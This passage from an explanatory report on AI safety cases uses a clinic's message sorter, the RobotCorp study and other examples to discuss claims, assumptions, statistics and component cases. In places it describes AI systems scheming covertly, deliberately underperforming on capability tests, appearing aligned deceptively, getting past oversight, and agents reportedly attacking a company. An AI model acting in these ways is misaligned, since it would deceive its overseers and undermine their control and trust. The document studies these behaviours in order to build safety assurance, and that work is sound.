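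### Goals with operating conditions

A goal in any of these forms can have conditions. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims in AI safety cases into types that can overlap.

| Type of claim | Example, shortened from the paper | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved workplaces | What counts as acceptable |
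| Marginal | The system is at least as safe as its previous version on relevant tests | How safe the previous version was |
| Constrained | The system is safe with text from internal sources and authorised users | What happens with other text or users |
| Envelope-constrained | The system is safe within tested limits, and stops or hands over to a person outside them | Whether it detects the limits in time |
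| Control-based | The system cannot connect to the internet | Whether it can do harm without a connection |
| Intrinsic | The system cannot start tasks without a person's instruction | Whether the tasks people give it do harm |

The control-based and intrinsic examples belong in a specification, because the clinic's sorter could satisfy both and still leave a case of chest pain at the bottom of the queue.

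If the clinic promises prompt reading only on days with fewer than 500 messages, its constrained claim stops applying when a flu outbreak pushes the count to 500 or more. An envelope-constrained version would add that the system calls in a second nurse at the 500th message, but the clinic would then need evidence that the system makes the call and that the nurse comes.

Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims often rely on a baseline with no indication of whether anyone assessed it. They also found that at most a tenth of the studies connected claims to monitoring after deployment.

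### What a usable goal contains

Two people with the same records should be able to agree on whether the clinic met its goal, so the goal has to specify the kind of harm and how large it must be to count. Google DeepMind's case did not do this for "severe harm". Clymer and colleagues suggest billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as the size of a catastrophe. They attribute a catastrophe to the AI systems if it would have been unlikely without the systems' direct involvement. The clinic needs a similar attribution rule for messages that are late because the portal was down.

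The goal must also define the population, meaning the cases that count. The wildfire requirement covers only fires that the satellite's instrument captures. A fire that burns out between two passes isn't in the total, so the system could identify 95% of captured fires and still miss many others. The goal must also state a period, because a rate per message, per flight hour or per plant-year means little until the reader knows how many messages, hours or plant-years there will be. Even when the goal sets a fixed threshold, a baseline shows whether the deployment improved anything.

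Finally, somebody must be able to observe the outcome stated in the goal. The satellite service must alert the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting, which is hard to check if nobody saw the fire start. At the clinic, the nurse eventually reads all 400 messages and can mark the urgent ones that the sorter missed. If the nurse stopped reading unflagged messages, those misses would not be recorded, and the sorter would appear to catch every urgent message.

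With these details, the clinic's goal becomes:

> In the twelve months after switch-on, at most 1 in 1,000 messages that mention a symptom on the clinic's urgent list wait more than 60 minutes after arriving for a nurse to open them, whatever the cause of the delay. The nurse marks urgent messages while reading the whole queue, and waiting times come from the system's log. The clinic publishes the result beside the same figure for the previous year.

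Who decides that 1 in 1,000 is low enough is a separate question.

### The cost of measuring a rare failure

A low threshold takes a lot of evidence to support. If each urgent message has a probability p of being late, and delays are independent, the chance that n messages in a row are all on time is (1 − p)^n. To support "at most 1 in 1,000" at 95% confidence with no failures, the clinic needs a run so long that it would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were 1 in 1,000:

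> 0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Statisticians simplify this to the rule of three, by which the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n after n trials without a failure. The clinic therefore needs about 3,000 urgent messages without a late one. At eight a day, that takes 375 days, ten days longer than the year its safety case covers.

One late message raises the requirement to about 4,740 messages, or 593 days. Even if the clinic's true rate of late messages is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 messages without one.

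The clinic can test the sorter much faster on last year's 2,920 urgent messages, which is almost enough, but that test can't measure how quickly the nurse will open flagged messages. Ten similar clinics could collect 3,000 messages in 38 days if they pooled their records, though this adds the assumption that their nurses and patients behave alike. Pooling would help even more with the messages in other languages, because one clinic gets only 146 a year and would need more than 20 years to support the same rate for that group alone. Delays also tend to cluster on busy days, so 3,000 messages can contain less information than the formula assumes.

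Counting failures directly is impractical for very rare events. Showing that an aircraft system meets the aviation limit would take three billion flight hours without a failure, and showing that the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.1% per deployment would take about 3,000 comparable deployments without a catastrophe. Engineers have to estimate such risks indirectly, from what they can measure about the parts of a system and the ways it could fail.

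### When a proxy is met and the goal is missed

A proxy is a measure that people use in place of the goal because it is quicker or safer to observe. The clinic's proxy might be the share of messages that the sorter classifies correctly. But 392 of its 400 daily messages are not urgent, so a sorter that never flags anything is correct 98% of the time and misses every urgent message.

Proxies for dangerous abilities can fail less obviously. Nobody can safely test whether a model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, so Clymer and colleagues describe giving it a harmless task, such as correctly answering more than half of a set of questions about the subject. If the model fails, the developer infers that it cannot help with the weapon. This inference can be wrong if the testers prompted the model badly, if the model deliberately underperformed, or if terrorists could use it in a way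 that the questions don't cover. The paper recommends training the model further on the test tasks to bring out hidden ability, and leaving a margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous.

Even an accurate measure of a model's abilities is only a proxy for risk, because risk also depends on who is trying to misuse the model and can rise while its abilities stay the same. Ziosi and colleagues report that frontier developers mostly define acceptable risk through capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, half of the 12 developers scored 10% or less for justifying their combinations of thresholds and safeguards, and made no visible attempt to show that these kept the remaining risk acceptable.

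The government purchasing pilot shows how this can arise. The government wants accurate and fair scores, but the team had no right answers to compare them with, so it measured whether reviewers were consistent. Two reviewers can be consistent and both wrong, for instance if each marks down suppliers they haven't heard of. Regular use could widen the gap between consistency and accuracy. In the trial, the reviewers assessed the bids independently, but the system is also meant to give the human reviewer structured assessments and justifications. If a busy reviewer began to copy these, inconsistency would fall close to zero, even if the scores became less accurate. Lee and colleagues do not report that this happened, and their consistency figures could not have revealed it. The team could plant known faults in some of the synthetic bids, such as a missing certificate or a wrong total, and count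 how many each pair of reviewers finds.

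## Which assumptions must be listed, and how are they found?

The clinic's top-level claim applies only while "the clinic matches its written description", but the description can't include every fact the claim depends on, such as the sorter having electricity or the nurse being able to read. A workable rule is to list an assumption if it could realistically turn out to be false during the twelve months the claim covers, and the claim could fail as a result. Under this rule, the clinic must include the nurse's lunch break but can leave out the nurse's literacy.

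People are poor judges of what could realistically go wrong if they have never seen it happen. One remedy is to sort the assumptions by subject in a table and look for empty rows.

| What the assumption concerns | The clinic's assumption | How it could turn out false |
|---|---|---|
| Users and their inputs | Patients name their symptoms in the message | A patient with chest pain writes only "please ring me" |
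| People who misuse the system | Few patients exaggerate to get a faster answer | Word spreads that mentioning chest pain moves a message up the queue |
| Staff who check its work | The nurse reads the whole queue, including unflagged messages | After a quiet month, the nurse stops at the last flagged message |
| Networks and data | The portal passes on each message within seconds | Overnight maintenance holds messages back until morning |
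| Suppliers' models | The model inside version 1.0 stays the same | The supplier swaps the model without telling the clinic |
| Other AI systems | Patients write their own messages | A patient's AI assistant turns "crushing pain" into "some discomfort" |
| Law and institutions | The clinic may lawfully send messages to the supplier's servers | A regulator restricts where patient data can go |

The supplier's row is easy to overlook because the clinic may never see the model. Lee and colleagues warn that companies often build AI applications on another firm's model, which can change without notice and outside their control. A table like this helps with coverage, but the clinic still has to work out what to write in each row.

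### What each controller has to know

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards before an accident happens. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a control problem, because accidents can happen even when every component meets its requirements. In one of its examples, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices worked as intended, but the company had in effect assumed that any car moving with its engine off was being stolen.

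The method has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, the hazards that lead to them and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system, by which actions, and what feedback comes back.
3. Look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen, or why a safe one might have no effect.

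In the first step, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. The designers of a nuclear power plant can't control the wind, so the hazard is a release of radioactive material, even if the wind might carry it away from the nearest city. This definition prevents an author from unknowingly relying on favourable weather. At the clinic, the hazard is an urgent message that no nurse has opened after 60 minutes, even though many of the patients would come to no harm.

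The second step is the most useful one for finding assumptions. In the lecture slides *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) explains that every controller acts on a "process model", its current picture of the thing it controls. The picture comes from feedback, and an action that fits the picture can be disastrous if the picture is wrong. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, the vibration produced a false touchdown signal, so the software shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

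Human controllers can make the same kind of mistake. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so reverse thrust did not deploy. The pilots expected it to deploy as it always had, and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

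An author can therefore go round the control structure and ask what each controller has to know, and how it finds out. The clinic's answers might be:

| Controller | Action | What the controller has to know | Source of the information | Assumption this reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter | Flags a message | Whether the patient has a symptom on the urgent list | The message | Patients name their symptoms |
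| Nurse | Opens flagged messages | That one is waiting | An alert on the screen | The nurse can see the screen while treating a patient |
| Clinic manager | Sets the rota | How many flagged messages each shift receives | A monthly report from the system's log | The number changes little within a month |
| Supplier | Updates the sorter | Which symptoms the clinic counts as urgent | The clinic's list | The clinic sends the supplier every new version of the list |

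*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to a machine-learning system, supplies a checklist for the third step. It covers what happens if an action is absent, incorrect, mistimed, in the wrong sequence, prolonged or stopped early. When the clinic applies these to the sorter's flag, most produce familiar problems, but "stopped early" produces a new one. If the flag disappears as soon as anyone opens the message, a receptionist who opens it to look up a phone number removes the flag, and the nurse never sees the flag. The clinic had been assuming that only nurses open flagged messages, but nobody had written this down because the receptionist was not in the diagram.

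Going through the checklist for every action is tedious. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that language models did this effectively, and that people then reviewed the results and decided which controllers to change.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to frontier AI. One hazard in the analysis is that a model's safeguards do not match its actual capabilities. The corresponding constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. Whoever controls the safeguards must therefore know what the model can do, so a safety case that relies on this constraint also assumes that the capability tests are accurate.

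Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they developed and teach the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of giving the data. The receptionist example also shows that STPA is limited by its diagram. It examines the people and machines in the diagram thoroughly, but an author who leaves someone out may find that person's part in an accident only by luck.

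### Obstacle analysis

Obstacle analysis begins with the goal. The author negates it, asks what in the world could make the negation true, and repeats the question until the answers are specific enough to check or prevent. Bennaceur and colleagues define an obstacle O with two conditions:

> D(θ), S ⊨ O and O ⇒ not R

Here θ is a set of circumstances, such as a child crossing the road in fog, and D(θ) describes the environment in those circumstances. The first condition means that O occurs when the system S operates in that environment. The second means that the requirement R fails whenever O occurs.

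For their automatic braking system, which has to stop for people at a pedestrian crossing, the analysis goes like this:

1. The goal is that pedestrians cross safely.
2. The goal depends on the car detecting the crossing and braking for it. It also depends on an assumption, that the crossing is visible.
3. The negations include "the car does not detect a pedestrian" and "the crossing is not visible".
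4. Fog could make the crossing invisible. A child could be too small in the camera image for the car to recognise.
5. The engineers decide whether each obstacle falls within the conditions for which they intend the car.
6. They change the system, the goal or the stated assumptions.

Bennaceur and colleagues found obstacles in their simulations with a program that searched for scenes in which the car collided, braked late or braked unnecessarily. They then separated failures in plausible conditions from failures in conditions outside the car's intended use. Fog at 50% of the simulator's scale was plausible, and the car failed to detect any child in it.

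Of the two obstacles, only fog makes the visibility assumption false. A small child on a clear day is in plain view, so the assumption holds and the car should still stop. An author who recorded both as "poor visibility" might restrict the car to clear weather and leave the more serious problem, failing to stop for small children, unfixed.

The team tried several repairs. Retraining the detector on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians reduced the collision rate in previously failing scenes from 100% to zero in normal weather, and the car also stopped every time in 50% fog. Retraining on only 50 examples of failures hardly helped. A larger detector was more accurate but slower, so the car still braked too late at short distances. A separate repair, which made the car begin braking gently when the detector was only 30% confident, reduced collisions with children from 100% to 8% (2 of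 25 runs).

These samples are small. The fog tests that first exposed the problem used five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the team repeated those five runs after retraining and all five succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The search also covers only features that someone has thought to include, and Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that it finds every failure. The experiments varied the pedestrian's size, clothing, distance and direction, as well as the weather. The published software can also add pets and running pedestrians.

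The clinic can do the same analysis on paper. It negates "a nurse opens every flagged message within 59 minutes" and looks for possible causes. One is that too many flagged messages arrive at once, perhaps because a local radio station told listeners with a rash to message their clinic. The analysis can stop at the number of messages, because the clinic can count them whatever the cause. If the nurse spends three minutes on each message, 20 take an hour. The obstacle is "more than 20 flagged messages arrive within 60 minutes", and the clinic adds its negation to the list of assumptions. This assumption is more useful than "the nurse has enough time" because the clinic can check it.

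### Operational design domains

Developers of self-driving cars describe the conditions a car is designed for in an operational design domain. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out how to write one. The developer works through three groups of conditions and states what the domain includes, excludes and allows only under certain conditions. The clinic could use the same headings.

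| Heading | On the road | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery (things that stay in place) | Lanes, junctions, signs | One portal, one queue, one list of urgent symptoms |
| Environmental conditions | Rain, light, connectivity | Fewer than 500 messages a day, and no delay over ten seconds in the network |
| Dynamic elements (things that move or act) | Other road users, the car itself | Patients who write in English, one nurse at the screen |

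The boundaries have to be objective. "Heavy rain" means different things to different drivers, so a rainfall boundary should be given in millimetres per hour. For the same reason, the clinic's boundary should be "500 messages" rather than "a busy day".

ISO distinguishes the design domain, which describes the conditions the car is designed to handle, from the target operational domain, which describes the conditions where it will actually run. Comparing the two reveals risky assumptions. For example, if 1 in 20 of the clinic's urgent messages is not in English, as before, a sorter designed for English leaves out far more urgent messages than the goal allows to be late.

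ISO expects gaps like this, because no practical description covers everything that happens on a real road. It therefore calls for a fallback when a car leaves its design domain, and for tests inside the domain, at its edge and outside it. The standard does not cover how to monitor the conditions once the car is in use. As a fallback, the clinic could flag every message that is not in English. If 5% of all messages are in other languages, that adds 20 flags a day, half of the 40 that the supplier's contract allows. The sorter also has to recognise when a message is not in English, which is a new claim that needs its own test.

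The method works best for conditions that can be measured in units, such as rainfall and daylight. The clarity of a patient's message has no unit, and two nurses might disagree about whether "I feel a bit funny" names a symptom. The clinic can use this method to describe its portal, hours and message volumes, and use obstacle analysis for what patients write.

### How the RobotCorp study drew its boundary

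Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a safety case for an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots share workspaces with people, for example in car factories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The main danger in the study is scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues an aim the company did not intend.

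| Inside the system | In the environment |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 as RobotCorp has set it up, with the software around it and its permissions | Gemini 2.5 as Google DeepMind supplies it |
| Checks on the code the agent writes | The internet and the wider network |
| Changes to the robots that limit the harm bad code can do | RobotCorp's corporate functions |
| Monitoring for attacks by the agent on the company's other systems | Laws, regulators and the person who makes the decision |

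Gemini appears on both sides because RobotCorp can vouch for what it has configured and tested, but not for how its supplier trained the model.

The top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. The team divided this risk among three causes: 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming. It left malice and mistakes, which account for three quarters of the permitted risk, to separate safety cases outside the project. The limits for those two causes are assumptions until somebody writes those safety cases.

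The three-month period addresses the objection that evidence from the first day is of little use for judging a version of the agent that arrives a month later. The team therefore tied its evidence to a configuration, meaning the model version, the software around the model and the agent's permissions. If any of these changes (from Gemini 2.5 to a Gemini 2.6, say), the agent can still propose code but cannot add it to the product until the new configuration has passed the checks. The claim can cover several configurations in turn, and RobotCorp commits to keeping it up to date for three months. Barrett and colleagues give no reason for choosing three months over one or six.

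The period limits when the agent writes code, but the study counts harm over the robots' whole working life, so an injury caused years later by code from the second month would still count. Suspending the agent would not remove that code, so the case also relies on physical limits built into the robots and, if the company detects scheming, on audits and recalls of robots it has already shipped.

The agent can also change while its configuration stays the same. The team member who examined the system's description worried that the agent might become more capable as it gathers context about the code and its reviewers. This would not change the version number, so it would not trigger a new check. Neither would an unannounced update by the supplier. RobotCorp's list therefore needs at least two more assumptions: that the context the agent gathers adds little to its abilities, and that the supplier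 announces every change to the model.

The team found other gaps by comparing its case with guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority on insiders, meaning employees who abuse their access. A scheming agent resembles an insider in some ways. The case had not considered that an agent might influence employees, teach a malicious employee new skills, or help an outsider get into the company's systems. The team had already held a group session to find objections, so guidance from another field can reveal assumptions that brainstorming misses. The clinic could try the same with guidance for staff who answer emergency calls.

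### Simplifications that are false but "true enough"

Some statements in a safety case are ones its writers know to be false. Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a deliberate simplification that is "true enough" for the decision and makes the important features easier to see. With an ordinary assumption, the writer doesn't know it to be false and may well hope it is true.

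The clinic might calculate the nurse's workload as if messages arrived evenly through the day, although patients write more in the morning. If the portal is open for ten hours and the sorter flags 40 messages, the average is four an hour, and the nurse can read 20. The simplification is good enough for an ordinary day, because the nurse could keep up even with a morning peak of three times the average. But it is misleading for the morning after a long weekend, when more than half the flags might arrive in the first hour and the nurse would fall behind.

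RobotCorp's team searched its case for simplifications of this kind. It first rewrote the argument so that every substitution of one thing for another was explicit. It then classified each candidate as a felicitous falsehood, a useful assumption or a reason for doubt. The team tested four candidates, all inherited from Google DeepMind's safety case:

- An AI system's ability to act unnoticed is equivalent to a person's.
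- Oversight that works on people works equally well on AI systems.
- Situational awareness, meaning a model's grasp of its own circumstances, consists of exactly three components.
- A model without stealth and situational awareness cannot cause unacceptable harm.

None of the candidates qualified. The team had already replaced the one about oversight, and it recorded three as reasons for doubt because they lacked enough evidence. The search is still worth doing because it makes the author explain why a simplification is harmless. But because no candidate qualified, the study doesn't show what evidence would be enough to accept one.

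### A register entry

The clinic needs to keep its assumptions together, in a register that its staff can use after switch-on. The entry for the assumption about message volume might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | At most 20 flagged messages arrive in any 60-minute period while one nurse is on duty |
| Claims that rest on it | A nurse opens every flagged message within 59 minutes, and through this the top-level claim |
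| Evidence | The clinic ran last year's messages through the sorter, and the busiest hour produced 14 flags |
| Owner | The clinic manager |
| Sign of failure | Ten flagged messages are waiting at the same time |
| Response | The system calls in a second nurse. If this happens on more than three days in a month, the medical director reviews the safety case |

The sign of failure should appear before the assumption fails. Ten waiting messages take one nurse half an hour, which leaves about half an hour for a second nurse to arrive. The owner should be able to act on the sign. The supplier knows more about the sorter than the manager does, but it can't change the rota. Under "evidence", the clinic should also record what last year was like, because 14 flags in a mild winter are weak evidence of how many to expect in a severe one.

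Barrett and colleagues propose a related register in which the decision-maker records how well they understand each part of the case and whether the decision depends on that understanding. In the RobotCorp trial, the team member examining the system's description understood only the role of Gemini's internal design, and judged this acceptable because only the model's results mattered. At the clinic, the medical director could say the same about the sorter's model, but does need to understand why 21 flagged messages in an hour would be a problem.

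### When to bring an assumption inside the boundary

Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the system boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. By this rule, the boundary in the clinic's first draft was too narrow, because it left out the nurse, whom the clinic employs and schedules. A safety case with that boundary has to assume that the nurse is on time often enough for the clinic to meet its goal, and the clinic's records show that this is false.

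The clinic can instead define the system as the sorter, the screen alert, the rota and the second nurse. It then has to support the claim that "nurses are late for at most 0.5 flagged messages in 1,000". If no nurse is late, this takes about 6,000 observations at 95% confidence. Every flagged message can count, not just the urgent ones, because a nurse can't tell whether the sorter was right until they open the message. At 40 flags a day, the clinic would have 6,000 observations in 150 days, while urgent messages alone would take roughly two years.

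RobotCorp's team widened its boundary for a similar reason. It could not make a convincing case for the agent as first proposed, so it added the software development process, the way the company learns from problems, and the robots' surroundings, which allowed it to include new safeguards. It also dropped the inherited assumption that oversight works as well on AI systems as on people, because nobody had quantified it and no measurement could count against it. The team replaced it with the testable claim that the company's checks would catch at least a proportion E of the harmful changes that testers plant, without too many false alarms.

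However, the team has not yet given E a value and says it still has to gather the evidence for all the new checks on code. It also narrowed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safety work. A team that brings an assumption inside the boundary has to support it, and without evidence, widening the boundary makes the case no stronger than leaving it with a long list of assumptions.

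An author may also be tempted to place a difficult part of the system outside the safety case's boundary. Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask whether a case is coherent only because its author narrowed the boundary. The clinic would be doing this if it excluded the nurse's lunch hour from its safety case but kept the portal open during that hour.

Patients' writing habits and the law have to stay outside the system because the clinic controls neither, but the clinic can make its goal depend less on them. For example, the portal could ask every patient to tick a box if they have chest pain or trouble breathing. The clinic would then rely less on patients to describe those symptoms clearly, although it would have to assume that they read the question.

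## Does a case for a general-purpose model hold in a customer's deployment?

The clinic's sorter runs on a general-purpose model that its supplier rents from an AI developer. Other customers use the same model to write advertisements or check computer code. A safety case is usually defined for a given application and operating environment, but the developer writing one for this model has no particular nurse, patients or opening hours to describe. The developer can describe an environment wide enough to include every customer, or leave each customer to argue that its own use is safe.

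### One case for every use

Buhl and colleagues defend the wide description. They take the operational context to be roughly the setting in which people use a model, including who can access it and how. "Anyone with a free online account, for any task" therefore counts as a context, and they expect many frontier AI safety cases to have one like it.

Such a case usually depends on an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for policymakers, suggests that a developer might show this for "any realistic setting". In terms of the relation D, S ⊨ R, the developer tries to show that R follows from S under every realistic D. If it succeeds, it does not need to know, for example, that one of its customers supplies a clinic.

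The argument covers only harms that the model can't cause in any setting. Buhl and colleagues limit their paper to catastrophes, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that can't cause a catastrophe can still put a message about chest pain at the bottom of a queue. They concede that nobody can assess every scenario one by one for a widely released model, and that developers may have to write cases for specific applications instead. A developer could exclude uses such as medical diagnosis from the scope, but might then have to explain how it will prevent them. The clinic would also need to know whether sorting messages by urgency counts as diagnosis.

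A broad case can reveal a risk that no customer sees. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model, and each accepts the limit in the RobotCorp study, a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months. If every company is exactly at its limit, an average of one company will suffer such harm every three months. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. In practice, a single flaw in the model could affect many companies at once. Even if each company's safety case is sound, the total risk could be more than society would accept.

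### Whether a model can be safe by itself

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on who receives it. A pharmacist and a person in a crisis might both ask how much paracetamol is fatal, and the model may have no way to tell them apart.

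Two later papers support this view. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) points out that most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and responses, without the users or the surrounding product, so their scores often fail to predict how safe a deployment will be. Lee and colleagues add that a model's behaviour depends strongly on its instructions, the documents it can search and the tools it can use. If the sorter's supplier added "flag a message only when you are certain" to the instructions, the sorter could miss more of the urgent messages even though the model had not changed.

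A reply on the Jural Networks blog, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements for either side are unhelpful. This is the more convincing position. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on its customers' filters, so it has to reduce the danger in the model itself. Other measures, such as having a nurse on duty, have to be part of the deployment because training cannot provide them.

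McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the two levels upstream and downstream safety. Upstream safety concerns dangers not tied to one application, such as a model that evades human control or explains how to make bombs. Downstream safety concerns a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on roads with a particular layout and speed limit. The clinic's late messages are a downstream problem, and the developer's broad case can't resolve it. An upstream claim could apply to every customer, as long as it doesn't depend on anything the customers have to supply.

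### Have AI developers abandoned established practice?

Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that AI developers have mostly taken the name and basic idea of safety cases from other industries and left out much of the method. They say Buhl's and Clymer's groups recommended safety cases for AI because other industries had used them successfully. That success is a reason for AI developers to write safety cases only if the techniques behind it carry over.

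One published AI safety argument gives evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" but no argument that the evidence is sufficient. Feakins and colleagues also object to the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues want evaluators to read alongside a safety case. The inventors of the risk case meant it to replace safety cases, and authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea.

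Their main complaint is that AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they could not find dangerous behaviour in it. Aerospace systems are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests are only one part of the argument. Customers can test a model but can't inspect the decisions behind its training. If those decisions are part of what makes the model safe, only the developer can supply the evidence.

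The criticism of timing is stronger than the claim that the whole rationale fails. Buhl and colleagues give other reasons for writing safety cases, and these do not depend on success in aviation. For example, an explicit argument exposes gaps and makes it easier to see what changes when a safeguard fails. Buhl and colleagues also describe a case that the developer starts during design and updates after release, although Feakins and colleagues consider this discussion brief.

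UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes similar uses without addressing the criticism directly. Engineers could consult an evolving case when deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about robbing a bank. If someone later published a way around the model's safeguards, an incident team could use the case to decide whether to strengthen them. These examples show how developers could use a case throughout a model's life, but they aren't evidence that developers do this.

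Lee and colleagues also doubt that established methods are enough for AI, partly because engineers cannot fully trace a model's behaviour to parts they understand. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods will not work well for AI, but still want developers to identify hazards, reduce each one and record who accepted the remaining risk.

Their own worked example covers development, deployment and the period after deployment. It addresses help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The top-level goal, "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", doesn't mention a customer or use. Covering all three stages would give the clinic better evidence about catastrophes, but it would still provide no evidence about the clinic's queue.

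### Why RobotCorp could not reuse Google DeepMind's case

RobotCorp's imaginary chief executive first wanted Gemini 2.5 for general use in the company. Barrett and colleagues hoped to use Google DeepMind's published safety case about scheming as a ready-made part of RobotCorp's own. They found it did not fit, and the decision became whether to use a coding agent for the product development team.

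Google DeepMind wrote its case for internal deployment, so it could assume that its own oversight existed and worked. RobotCorp would get the model without that oversight. Barrett and colleagues conclude that Google DeepMind's "inability case" was arguably a control case, meaning one that relies on safeguards around the model. A model that needs exceptional stealth to get past Google DeepMind's checks may need much less to get past a customer's.

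The harm threshold was also too high. The outside reviewers had used $1 billion for "severe harm", a hundred times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million. Their case therefore leaves out smaller losses that matter to RobotCorp, such as a $50 million recall of faulty robots. A case built for the $10 million limit would cover those as well as losses above $1 billion. Even if the reviewers had chosen a different figure, any threshold meant for harm to humanity would be far too high for a robot manufacturer.

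Even a case with the right threshold might not apply to what RobotCorp builds. One doubt the team rated as serious was that tools, memory and accumulated context could give the agent stealth that the tested model lacked. Google DeepMind's case also had unresolved weaknesses that would matter to any user. RobotCorp's draft keeps the inability argument as a supporting branch, but the team expects to delete that branch.

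### Component safety cases

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply a component safety case with each model. It would state the conditions under which the safety claim holds and what the customer must do to meet them. It would also describe how the model can fail or be attacked, and include test results that customers can use to judge what a scheming model could do. The results would apply to an identified configuration, so that customers know when a change has made the results out of date.

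Manufacturers in other industries already supply conditions of this kind.

| Standard | Where engineers use it | What the supplier provides |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electrical and electronic safety systems | A safety manual, which explains how to use a part safely and what its limits are |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Assumptions of use for a "safety element out of context", a part that its maker develops without a particular vehicle in mind |
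| EN 50129 | Railway signalling | Safety application conditions, which the equipment's users must meet for its safety case to hold |

A carmaker that buys a "safety element out of context" has to check the supplier's assumptions against the actual vehicle. If an assumption is wrong, someone has to change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference is harmless. Under the railway standard, whoever writes the larger safety case must show that the new system meets each condition, or pass the condition on to that system's user. This works like a chain of assume-guarantee contracts, and no condition should be lost between the manufacturer and the railway.

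For the sorter, the chain would run from the model's developer through the supplier to the clinic.

| Condition in the developer's case | Who must meet it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot send messages or change patient records | The supplier, which sets the model's permissions | A list of permissions and a test of each |
| The model receives only typed text | The supplier, whose software can reject anything else, with the clinic's portal set to match | A test with photographs and voice recordings |
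| A qualified person checks the messages that the model ranks as not urgent | The clinic, because the supplier employs no nurses | The log of opened messages |
| Nobody uses a new version of the model before testing it in the sorter | The developer announces each change and keeps the old version running, and the supplier runs the tests | The notice and a test report with the version number |

The last condition needs two parties because the supplier can't test a change it doesn't know about. A developer could misuse such a list by making customers responsible for things they can't control. For example, the condition "The customer prevents all harmful use" would protect the developer from blame without making anyone safer. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the party named for each condition has the authority and information to meet it.

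Information about failures is useful because customers would often take years to collect it. Suppose the developer reports that the model misses 1 urgent message in 1,000. The supplier has promised at most 1 in 2,000, so it adds a search for phrases such as "chest pain":

> P(sorter misses) = P(model misses) × P(search misses given that the model misses)

The search must catch at least half of the messages that the model misses. Testing it on ordinary urgent messages could overstate how many of these it catches, because the search and the model might both miss a vaguely worded message. The supplier needs to test the search on messages that the model has missed, and finding 100 of them would take about 100,000 urgent messages, or 34 years of the clinic's records. A developer with many customers could collect them much sooner, if those customers agreed to share them.

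A component case is harder to make when the developer doesn't know how the component will be used. Someone who builds an electric motor without knowing whether it will raise a car's window or turn its wheels can't say how dangerous a stall would be. A general-purpose model has far more uses than a motor, so its developer might write conditions that are too vague to check or so strict that few customers could meet them.

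Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposal to write a separate safety case for a model's initial training, because splitting development into parts can hide how the parts affect one another. They accept that safety cases in older industries include analyses of components, so their objection still allows a developer to pass a case to a customer, but the customer has to examine the combined system again. For example, the sorter's supplier could meet every condition in the table and still write instructions that make the model miss messages.

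Barrett and colleagues doubt that inability arguments will remain possible for the most capable systems. They cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and say the agents showed stealth and situational awareness. It would also help customers to have a convincing case that a model is aligned and so would not cause harm in any deployment, but Barrett and colleagues know of none. Customers therefore have to design safeguards and show that they work, which is difficult even with good information from the developer.

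### What EU law requires

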